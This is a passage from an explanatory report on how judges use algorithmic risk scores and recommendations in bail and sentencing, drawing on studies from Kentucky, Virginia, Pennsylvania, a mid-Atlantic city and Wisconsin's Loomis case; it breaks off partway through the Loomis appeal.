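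After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how a judge might use the information. The next four judges could explain counterfactuals correctly before deciding cases, but they too largely ignored them in their decisions. Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not what would follow if the defendant had a different past.

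A simpler explanation may be that the judges rely little on the recommendations, so evidence that one is fragile matters little to them. Most said they relied mainly on the charge and the record, and one said they never looked at the PSA's recommendations in court. These accounts may understate the PSA's influence, since people are poor at describing their own reasoning and judges may not like to admit that a formula guides them. Two of the judges also said they deferred to the recommendation in some cases, one of them when it was at either extreme.

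Some judges misunderstood the PSA itself, the interviews showed. One objected that a young man with a single charge had a 2 for "new criminal activity", apparently thinking the phrase meant the current charge and not a future arrest. The young man's age probably explained the score. Another judge believed that judges had been told to follow the recommendations. A researcher who had attended the training remembered them being told that they kept their discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

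A sample of eight judges is too small to show how common any of this is. They reacted so similarly to the counterfactuals that the similarity is probably not due to chance, but they might have reacted differently to a different display.

### Experiments with lay readers

Because judges are hard to recruit, larger experiments have used other people. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) hired 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested if released. A randomly chosen group also saw estimates from an algorithm that the researchers had built to resemble the tools in use.

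Each prediction scored 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for misconduct and 0 otherwise, so a perfect prediction scored 1. Participants averaged 0.756 without the algorithm's estimate and 0.786 with it. The algorithm alone averaged 0.807, so participants who saw its estimate would have done better on average by copying it. All three scores are modest, since answering 50% every time scores 0.75, and answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.79 if misconduct was as common in the sample as in the full data set.

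Participants could not tell how well they or the algorithm were predicting. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to predict, and their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Yet the intended role of risk scores relies on the reader knowing when to depart from them.

Participants in the experiment also responded differently to the algorithm depending on the defendant's race. When its estimate was higher than the average guess of people who had not seen it, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the estimate was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for both. The difference was small in percentage points. Higher estimates raised predictions by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this gap was on the edge of statistical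 significance.

Participants who departed from the algorithm's estimate went above it in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race itself did not explain these departures once Green and Chen accounted for facts such as prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The algorithm had already counted those facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice. A judge who reads the score and then the criminal record could easily do the same.

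A second experiment tested whether seeing a score changes how people act on a given level of risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,140 participants, about half for bail cases and half for applications for government home-improvement loans. Some participants predicted risk and others made decisions, either with or without an algorithm's estimate. Green and Chen separated the two tasks because estimating risk might make people think harder about it. They used the predictors' average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

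In the bail cases, participants gave more weight to perceived risk when they saw the score. Each extra ten percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, the chance of detention fell from about 28% to 22% for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%. It rose from about 70% to 79% for a defendant with a perceived risk of 60%.

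In a simulation based on these results, the extra weight on risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The racial gap therefore grew by 1.9 points, even though fewer defendants of both races were jailed. Green and Chen treat the wider gap as a harm, but a reformer who mainly wants fewer people in jail might accept it. Their stronger point is that no legislature voted to give risk more weight. The participants also didn't seem to notice that they were giving it more weight.

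In the loan cases, by contrast, the algorithm's estimates cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but participants did not reject fewer applications. They had become more cautious at every level of risk, which offset the drop in perceived risk.

One weakness is that the decision-makers never reported the risk they perceived. If seeing the score made people's estimates more alike, the average estimate would be closer to what each person believed, and decisions would appear to follow risk more closely even if nobody's priorities had changed. This could explain part of the bail result, but it doesn't easily explain the loan result.

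Most participants in the two experiments were lay people, and Green and Chen acknowledge that the results do not describe experts making real decisions. They argue that judges share many of the same biases and that lay people in earlier experiments behaved much like judges who use risk scores in practice. However, McPhee and colleagues' court professionals gave somewhat higher estimates for a white boy than for a Black boy with the same history, so the racial pattern may not carry over. Judges, unlike online participants, can also use scores to justify their decisions. According to interviews reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large criminal courts selectively cited scores to justify punitive pretrial decisions.

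## How judges use bail recommendations

Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Until 2011, judges decided for themselves how to use the results. That year, the legislature attached a recommended action to the existing risk levels. Because the risk calculation stayed the same, Kentucky offers unusually clear evidence of how adding a recommendation to a prediction affects judges' decisions.

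### Kentucky's 2011 reform

The reform, House Bill 463, was a response to a growing jail and prison population. From June 2011, it recommended release without money bail for every low- or moderate-risk defendant and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges made bail decisions. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant in jail and added up points on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the point total. The judge then decided in a few minutes.

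After the reform, the call had to cover the risk level and any recommendation. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which were about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The recommendation was therefore meant to make judges more lenient overall, as well as to help them choose whom to release.

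The reform seemed to work at first. In a 2018 study, law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform (The Intercept, 2020). The gain soon began to shrink, and by the start of 2016 more than half of it had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

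Stevenson's study covers the reform as a whole, so it cannot show which part worked or why the effect faded. The bill was about 150 pages long and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, while the effect was fading. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* links the decline to weakening support for the tool among court administrators.

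### How a recommendation can change a judge's decision

Albright begins with a model of a judge who worries about blame, in order to separate the recommendation from the rest of the reform. Requiring money bail is safer for such a judge. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have led to trouble. If the defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge's caution looks justified. But if the judge grants release without money bail and the defendant commits a crime or misses court, the decision looks like a mistake.

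Let *q* be the chance of misconduct if the judge does not require money, and *M* the cost to the judge of the blame that follows. Let *d* be the chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail, and *J* the cost that the judge attaches to jailing someone. The judge requires money bail when *qM* is greater than *dJ*, which means when

*q* > *dJ* / *M*.

A lenient recommendation does not change *q*, the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk, because the judge already knew the risk level. It lowers *M*, the judge's penalty for a lenient decision that turns out badly, because a judge who followed the legislature's advice can share the blame with the legislature. A lower *M* raises the level of risk at which the judge requires money bail, so fewer defendants reach it.

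Suppose *d* is 60%, *J* is 1 and *M* is 3. The judge requires money from anyone whose risk is above 20%. If the recommendation cuts *M* to 2, the cutoff rises to 30%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 30% are now released without paying, even though the judge thinks they are as risky as before.

Under a rival theory, a recommendation affects a judge's decision only by providing information about risk. If so, the recommendation should have had no effect in Kentucky, where judges could already hear the risk level.

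Albright tested the two theories on about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose 15 percentage points among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

That estimate overstates the effect of the recommendation alone, because the reform also required officers and judges to discuss risk levels, which they could previously skip. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions at the cutoff was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

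Albright then applied this correction at the line between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops. The recommendation by itself raised the share of lenient decisions there by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted release without money bail to 16% of defendants just above the line, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

A second check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

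These results are strong evidence against the theory that recommendations only convey information, but weaker evidence that judges follow them to avoid blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing meant they didn't have to give a reason. Albright supports the blame theory with some anecdotes. In New York City, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

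McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, present a more general theory in which a recommendation changes what a decision-maker prefers as well as what they believe. They show that people can then respond too strongly to recommendations, and suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its advice. Withholding advice suits a designer who wants the most accurate decisions. But Kentucky's legislature wanted less use of money bail, so its reform was meant to make judges respond strongly to the recommendations.

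Albright's data cover less than three months before the reform, so the estimates for that period are noisy. The data end in mid-2013, so they do not conflict with Stevenson's finding that the effect later faded. The recommendation had a large effect in the first two years after the reform, but judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

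An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) also compared the reform's effects by race. Before the reform, judges treated Black and white defendants about equally if they were low or moderate risk. The recommendation then raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges therefore overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores.

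Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have remained even if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright puts that gap at 3.3 points across all risk levels, while the actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright compared defendants seen by the same judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Some judges may still have treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones, but that would explain only a small part of the statewide gap.

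Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation may protect them less from political criticism in racially mixed counties. The evidence for this is thin, because these counties also tend to be more urban, and judges in cities may respond less to the recommendation for reasons unrelated to race. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. Whatever the judges' reasons, a uniform recommendation widened the racial gap because judges could ignore it and did so most in the counties where many Black defendants lived.

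### Differences between judges

Judges elsewhere also vary widely in how often they follow recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, measured how often judges released defendants when the tool recommended it. Of the judges studied, 15% did so less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time. Two people with the same recommendation could therefore have very different chances of release depending on the judge.

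Judges who departed from the recommendation often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. A judge's age, previous occupation and area also helped predict how often they followed the recommendation. Half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges.

Judges who followed the recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them least, but reoffending rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who complied more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the least compliant judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people and narrow racial disparities without harming public safety.

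The conclusion depends on the two groups of judges handling similar defendants, and they may not, because the area a judge serves helps predict compliance. The finding on race is still compatible with Kentucky's experience. The racial gap there would have been smaller if judges had complied fully, but their compliance was partial and uneven.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

The 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues could not test whether overrides correct a tool's mistakes, because it compared judges' decisions with those of an algorithm working alone. That test would compare the tool alone with the tool plus a judge who makes the final decision.

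*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made that comparison for 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation. The tool recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest and release for everyone else.

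For every 1,000 defendants, the tool recommended release for about 840 and detention for about 160. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, so about 100 of those 840 people stayed in jail. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain, so about 85 of those 160 went free. About as many people went free as the tool recommended, but some of them were people it had recommended detaining.

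Judges responded to the tool. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where its advice changed from release to detention. The score also changes at that threshold, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the recommendation alone.

A judge may override a tool because of a different view of how many people to release or which people are risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only how well judges identify risky people. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of every 100 defendants. The researchers compared the share of those 80 who would miss court or be arrested (the misconduct rate) with the share if the tool had also released 80, choosing those with the lowest scores. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order will have the same misconduct rate as the tool, and a judge who is better at spotting risk will have a lower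 one.

The selective labels problem arises here too, because the tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed. The researchers addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share the judge released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released all of them. This let them estimate the tool's misconduct rate at that score.

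On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding the tool's recommendations at random. The researchers estimated these shares for the group as a whole because the figures for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably which judges were good.

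The result relies heavily on the extended trend lines. If the analysis did not use the chance assignment of judges, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they drew the trend in several other ways, which makes the main finding more credible, but it remains an estimate about people whose outcomes no one observed.

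Another limitation is that the researchers counted defendants who could not pay money bail as detained, even if the judge had expected them to pay it. In some apparent overrides, the judge may therefore have simply misjudged what the defendant could afford, and the weaker judges did use money bail more often.

In about 8% of the city's cases, a pretrial officer had recommended overriding the tool before its recommendation reached the judge, nearly always in favour of detention. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions and visited eight jurisdictions, found that officers, like judges, can override the tool. A judge who departs from the tool may therefore be following a pretrial officer's advice.

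### Risk scores as a justification

Judges also use scores to explain their decisions. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) found that judges in four large criminal courts cited scores selectively, in support of punitive decisions. The study draws on interviews with 27 of the 61 judges assigned to pretrial hearings there and with 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, as well as 50 hours of observation in one of the courts. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes.

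These punitive decisions eased one of three pressures on judges. Heavy caseloads and scarce resources pushed them to decide quickly. The law required them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions. They also had to follow the law under public scrutiny, and risked criticism if a release went wrong. A score gave them a seemingly objective reason for decisions that eased these pressures.

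In both Albright's and Esthappan's accounts, the tool protects judges from criticism. But Kentucky's new recommendation supported only leniency, while the judges Esthappan studied could choose when to mention a score and used it to support severity. A reform that aims to reduce detention may therefore work better with a recommendation to release than with a score that judges can cite or ignore as they like.

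A judge who cites a high score when ordering electronic monitoring might have ordered it anyway, in which case the score changes the stated reasons but not the outcome. Judges may also describe their habits inaccurately. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, had required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

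### Why judges override

The best evidence that judges have useful private information (facts the tool leaves out) comes from the 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who outperformed the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used.

Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate judges' decisions using only the facts the tool used, to find out what these judges were doing differently. The better judges outperformed the imitation, so they were probably using other useful information. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation, which suggests that the extra information they used led them to make worse decisions.

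In a survey, the better judges attached far more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, while the others attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also made more use of conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These contrasts are suggestive at most, because the better judges were only a tenth of the 62, or about six people.

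Judges in this city generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which the defendant attended by video link. The better judges therefore did not need to meet the defendant to gain their advantage. The report contained details that the tool did not use, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim. Some of these details could be added to a future tool, or other judges could be trained to look for them.

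Several findings suggest that many overrides are mistakes. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings that predict more. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, becoming much more likely to jail other defendants whose recorded risk was low. The researchers detected no resulting change in misconduct.

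Angelova and colleagues treat this as a failure to ignore irrelevant news. Albright points out that it could also come from fear of blame, since after a shocking crime any lenient decision is riskier for the judge's reputation. If so, the judge may already understand the defendant's risk, and better training in prediction would do little. A lenient recommendation might help, because the judge would bear less of the blame.

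Racial bias is harder to establish. The most direct evidence is the weaker judges' survey answers about race, but the survey did not connect those answers to particular decisions. Kentucky's figures show that overrides harmed Black defendants as a group, and that most of the harm came from differences between judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who were more accurate than the tool were also fairer, so overriding a tool does not have to increase racial disparities.

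Finally, a judge may understand the risk but disagree with the tool's designers about what to do. The law in the mid-Atlantic city leaves little room for this, because judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested. A judge could still care more about violence than about missed hearings, so Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, so different aims probably do not explain why so many judges did worse than the tool.

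In Kentucky, much of the disagreement between judges and the recommendations was probably about how much risk the public should bear. The legislature recommended leniency for 90% of cases in a state where judges had granted it in 32%. The law let judges take a stricter view and override a recommendation for almost any stated reason. In RAND's study, however, the defendants of the judges who released the fewest people reoffended at the same rate as other judges' defendants, which weakens the case for strictness.

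## How judges use risk scores in sentencing

Under bail law, judges mainly have to predict what a defendant will do before trial, but at sentencing they also have to punish. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley of the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited four main purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping an offender away from the public. A score for the risk of reoffending helps a judge decide whether segregation is needed to protect the public. It does not measure how much punishment a crime deserves or whether a sentence would deter other people.

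*Assessing Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2019) reports that states using risk scores at sentencing have generally followed a compromise the legal scholar Norval Morris proposed in 1974. The degree to which an offender is to blame sets an upper limit on the punishment, and a judge may consider risk within that limit. The compromise is hard to apply when one fact affects both blame and risk. A 20-year-old thief is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old with the same record, but courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes.

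### Virginia's plan to divert low-risk offenders

In 1994, Virginia's legislature abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the risk assessment tool that the state's new sentencing commission built to meet this goal. Courts across the state began using the tool in July 2002.

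The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which factors correlated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The tool assigned points for those factors, which included age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. The commission then set a cutoff meant to identify the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. The tool covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

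A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets. If the offender scored below the cutoff, the officer ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. For someone facing prison, the alternative could be probation or a shorter stay in a local jail. For someone facing jail, it meant a sentence without custody. Judges could find the score on a later page, but they were not given a reoffending rate.

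Judges in Virginia had to give written reasons for departing from the sentencing guidelines, but not for ignoring a tick recommending an alternative sentence, because the ordinary guideline sentence still counted as compliant. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence agreed in advance, and prosecutors could see the risk result while they negotiated. Virginia's figures therefore reflect the choices of prosecutors as well as judges.

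### The effect on sentences and crime

Stevenson and Doleac first compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, but only those below the cutoff were recommended for diversion. They were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced decisions, although fewer than half of the people who received it were diverted.

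That comparison cannot show whether the tool reduced incarceration overall, so Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for the tool with offenders who were not, before and after its adoption. If *E* is the average outcome for eligible offenders and *N* the average for the others, the estimated effect is

(*E* after − *E* before) − (*N* after − *N* before).

Subtracting the change among ineligible offenders removes the effect of anything that influenced all felony cases alike, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. The estimates in the table come from Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) and cover about 64,600 cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors.

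| Outcome | Eligible offenders before the tool | Estimated effect of the tool | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79.1% | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 points |
| Sentence length | not comparable | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19.2% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 points |

The legislature hoped to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from incarceration, but incarceration did not measurably fall. Since people just below the cutoff received more lenient sentences, others must have received harsher ones. The tool never recommended a harsher sentence for a nonviolent offender, but judges and prosecutors may have treated a blank box, where the tool made no recommendation, as a warning.

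Crime did not fall when custody moved from low-risk to high-risk offenders, although that change should at least have reduced it. The data rule out all but a tiny reduction. Stevenson made the same point in a social media post in January 2024.

Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. They found no sign of one possible explanation, that jail or prison made the riskier offenders more likely to commit crimes later and so cancelled out the benefit of locking them up.

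Weak prediction is a more plausible part of the explanation. Between one person who reoffended and one who did not, the tool gives the reoffender the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report figures of 57% to 75% for sentencing tools in larger studies, so Virginia's is near the bottom. But a machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac trained on many more facts reached only 59%. The people eligible for the tool were similar, which makes it hard for any formula to predict which of them will reoffend.

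Judges appeared to use the tool less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Virginia replaced it with a revised version in 2013. The commission's research on the new version looked promising, with 12% of low-risk drug offenders convicted of another felony within three years, compared with 44% of higher-risk ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that replacing the tool affected incarceration, sentence lengths or reoffending.

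Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only make the guidelines harsher. It raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with higher scores. People just above a cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. Yet sentences for rape fell on average after Virginia introduced the tool, because judges became more lenient with people who scored low.

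Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism, much as Albright argued that Kentucky's lenient recommendations did. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that judges face worse consequences when someone they release commits a new crime than when they imprison someone needlessly. The evidence from Virginia is more limited, because sex offenders made up only 3% of the felony cases.

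### Youth as risk and as a reason for leniency

Age counted heavily in the score for nonviolent offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more adult terms of incarceration added 9, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group. Young offenders were therefore much less likely to get the recommendation for an alternative sentence.

Judges showed leniency toward young offenders, who in the tool's first two years received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same risk score, guideline recommendation and judge. Even so, relative to older offenders, the tool raised the chance of incarceration for offenders under 23 by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, these relative increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

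Whether leniency toward young offenders counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the sentence. A judge who wants to prevent as much crime as possible should be strict with young offenders, who reoffend most, but one who thinks immaturity reduces blame has a good legal reason to depart from the score. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier researchers may have mistaken such leniency for poor forecasting, in bail cases as well as at sentencing.

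In its published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) concludes that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. The size of the benefit depends on how adherence is defined, since the recommendation for someone facing prison could be probation or a shorter jail term. In the appendix's four alternative simulations, sentences became 12% to 51% shorter. The share of people incarcerated fell by 7 to 19 percentage points in three of them and rose by 5 points in the fourth.

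The rise probably comes from the method. That simulation gave each higher-risk offender the average sentence for similar people, so it assigned some time in custody to people whom judges would not have incarcerated.

Black offenders had higher risk scores on average, but the tool did not measurably widen racial gaps in sentencing across the state, probably because judges had already been sentencing Black offenders more harshly. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black offenders' sentences. The racial gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the low-risk recommendation, partly because judges were more often lenient with white offenders who had high scores than with Black offenders who had the same scores.

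### Virginia judges and the shortage of alternatives

By 2016, 46% of the offenders scored by the tool were rated low risk. Garrett and Monahan found that 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence, as did 23% of higher-risk offenders. In total, about a third of all offenders scored received one, which appears to exceed the legislature's original goal. But about 40% of those who received an alternative sentence had not been recommended for one, and nearly half of the alternative sentences included time in a local jail.

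Judges would probably have been more lenient with low-risk offenders even without the tool, so the gap between 42% and 23% does not measure how much they relied on it. The variation between judges is better evidence, since one gave alternative sentences to 7% of low-risk offenders and another to 85%.

To find out why, Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit judges, who handle felony cases. *Judging Risk* reports the answers of the 85 who replied. About eight in ten said they were familiar with the tool, and the same share thought sentences for drug and property crimes should take account of the risk of reoffending. One judge wrote of paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics", but about half of the judges always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third usually did.

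At least among the judges who replied, then, not knowing about the tool or disliking it explains only some of the disregard. Many judges complained of having nowhere to send people. Seven in ten rated local alternatives, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and another 5% called them virtually non-existent. One said it took 13 weeks to arrange a first interview with the local mental health service. Three-quarters said that more programmes would change how they sentenced. The availability of local programmes also came up as a factor in interviews for *Risk and Resources*, a related study.

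Records of treatment services support the judges' explanation. The likelihood of an alternative sentence without jail was 44% in the areas with the fewest treatment resources and 71% in the areas with the most. The explanation is plausible, because a recommendation for treatment is of little use to a judge whose county has none. But the pattern is only a correlation, and places that spend more on treatment may also have judges who believe in it more. The two percentages seem to describe only people who received some kind of alternative sentence, since just 42% of low-risk offenders received one at all.

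Garrett and Monahan also asked judges about a cheaper remedy: requiring them to give a written reason whenever they refused an alternative sentence to a low-risk offender. Six in ten judges thought this would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it, and several objected to the extra paperwork. Kentucky's experience suggests such a rule can be weak in practice, because judges there could satisfy it with a couple of words.

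### Pennsylvania's ignored instrument

Pennsylvania's judges used their tool even less. The legislature ordered a risk instrument for sentencing in 2010, and courts received it in July 2020. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 criminal court judges, for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case where it had changed what they did. Others called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

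The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument gives an offender up to 18 points for facts such as age and prior convictions. An early version would have shown judges the score and how it compared with other people's. From 2017 to 2019, the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public comments on the tool, most of them strongly critical. Many critics feared that it would reinforce racial bias. In response, the commission changed the design so that judges would not see the score.

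In the final version, judges see "Additional Information" if the offender is low or high risk, and "NA" if the offender is in between. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to order a pre-sentence report, which describes the offender's background. The commission hoped these reports would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. But low-risk and high-risk offenders get the same label, so it gives judges little reason to act.

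Pruss attributes the judges' lack of interest to how the courts and the commission were organised rather than to distrust of algorithms, since most of the judges wanted more data and several were enthusiastic about other risk tools. Each county already had its own habits about when to order a pre-sentence report, and the judges did not want to change them. In the largest counties, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the offender. As a concession to its critics, the commission had also removed the information that judges might have found useful.

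Many judges also knew almost nothing about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed. Another was attending a judicial training session by video while talking to Pruss. The commission's training campaign had coincided with the start of the pandemic.

Some judges had better reasons for ignoring the recommendation to order a pre-sentence report. A report could take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk offender might keep that person in jail longer than the sentence would have. Probation officers also feared getting many more requests, with no money to handle them. In these cases, following the recommendation could have worked against the tool's purpose.

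Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and Pruss discloses having campaigned against such technology. But judges who agree to an interview about a risk tool are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and the commission's own data showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The finding that judges ignored this tool is therefore convincing, but it gives weaker support to Pruss's broader case against risk instruments because these judges never saw a risk score. The outcome resembles what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, in that the formal programme left the judges' daily work unchanged.

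### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

Virginia and Pennsylvania built their tools for sentencing, while Wisconsin's courts began using COMPAS, a tool the corrections department already used. Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012, and its reports to sentencing judges came to include the scores. One of the tool's developers has said he did not design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin legal blog post *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*.

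A probation officer can use a high score to decide who needs frequent meetings or a place in drug treatment. A judge who uses the same score to choose between probation and prison is repurposing it, and the score may not suit that decision. The department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it when they did. It also warned them that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and had a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

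Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The prosecutor urged the judge to consider the scores.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge also treated the alleged shooting as a serious aggravating factor, as Wisconsin law allowed. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

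On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. The score described a group, but he was entitled to a sentence based on his own circumstances. It also took his gender into account.

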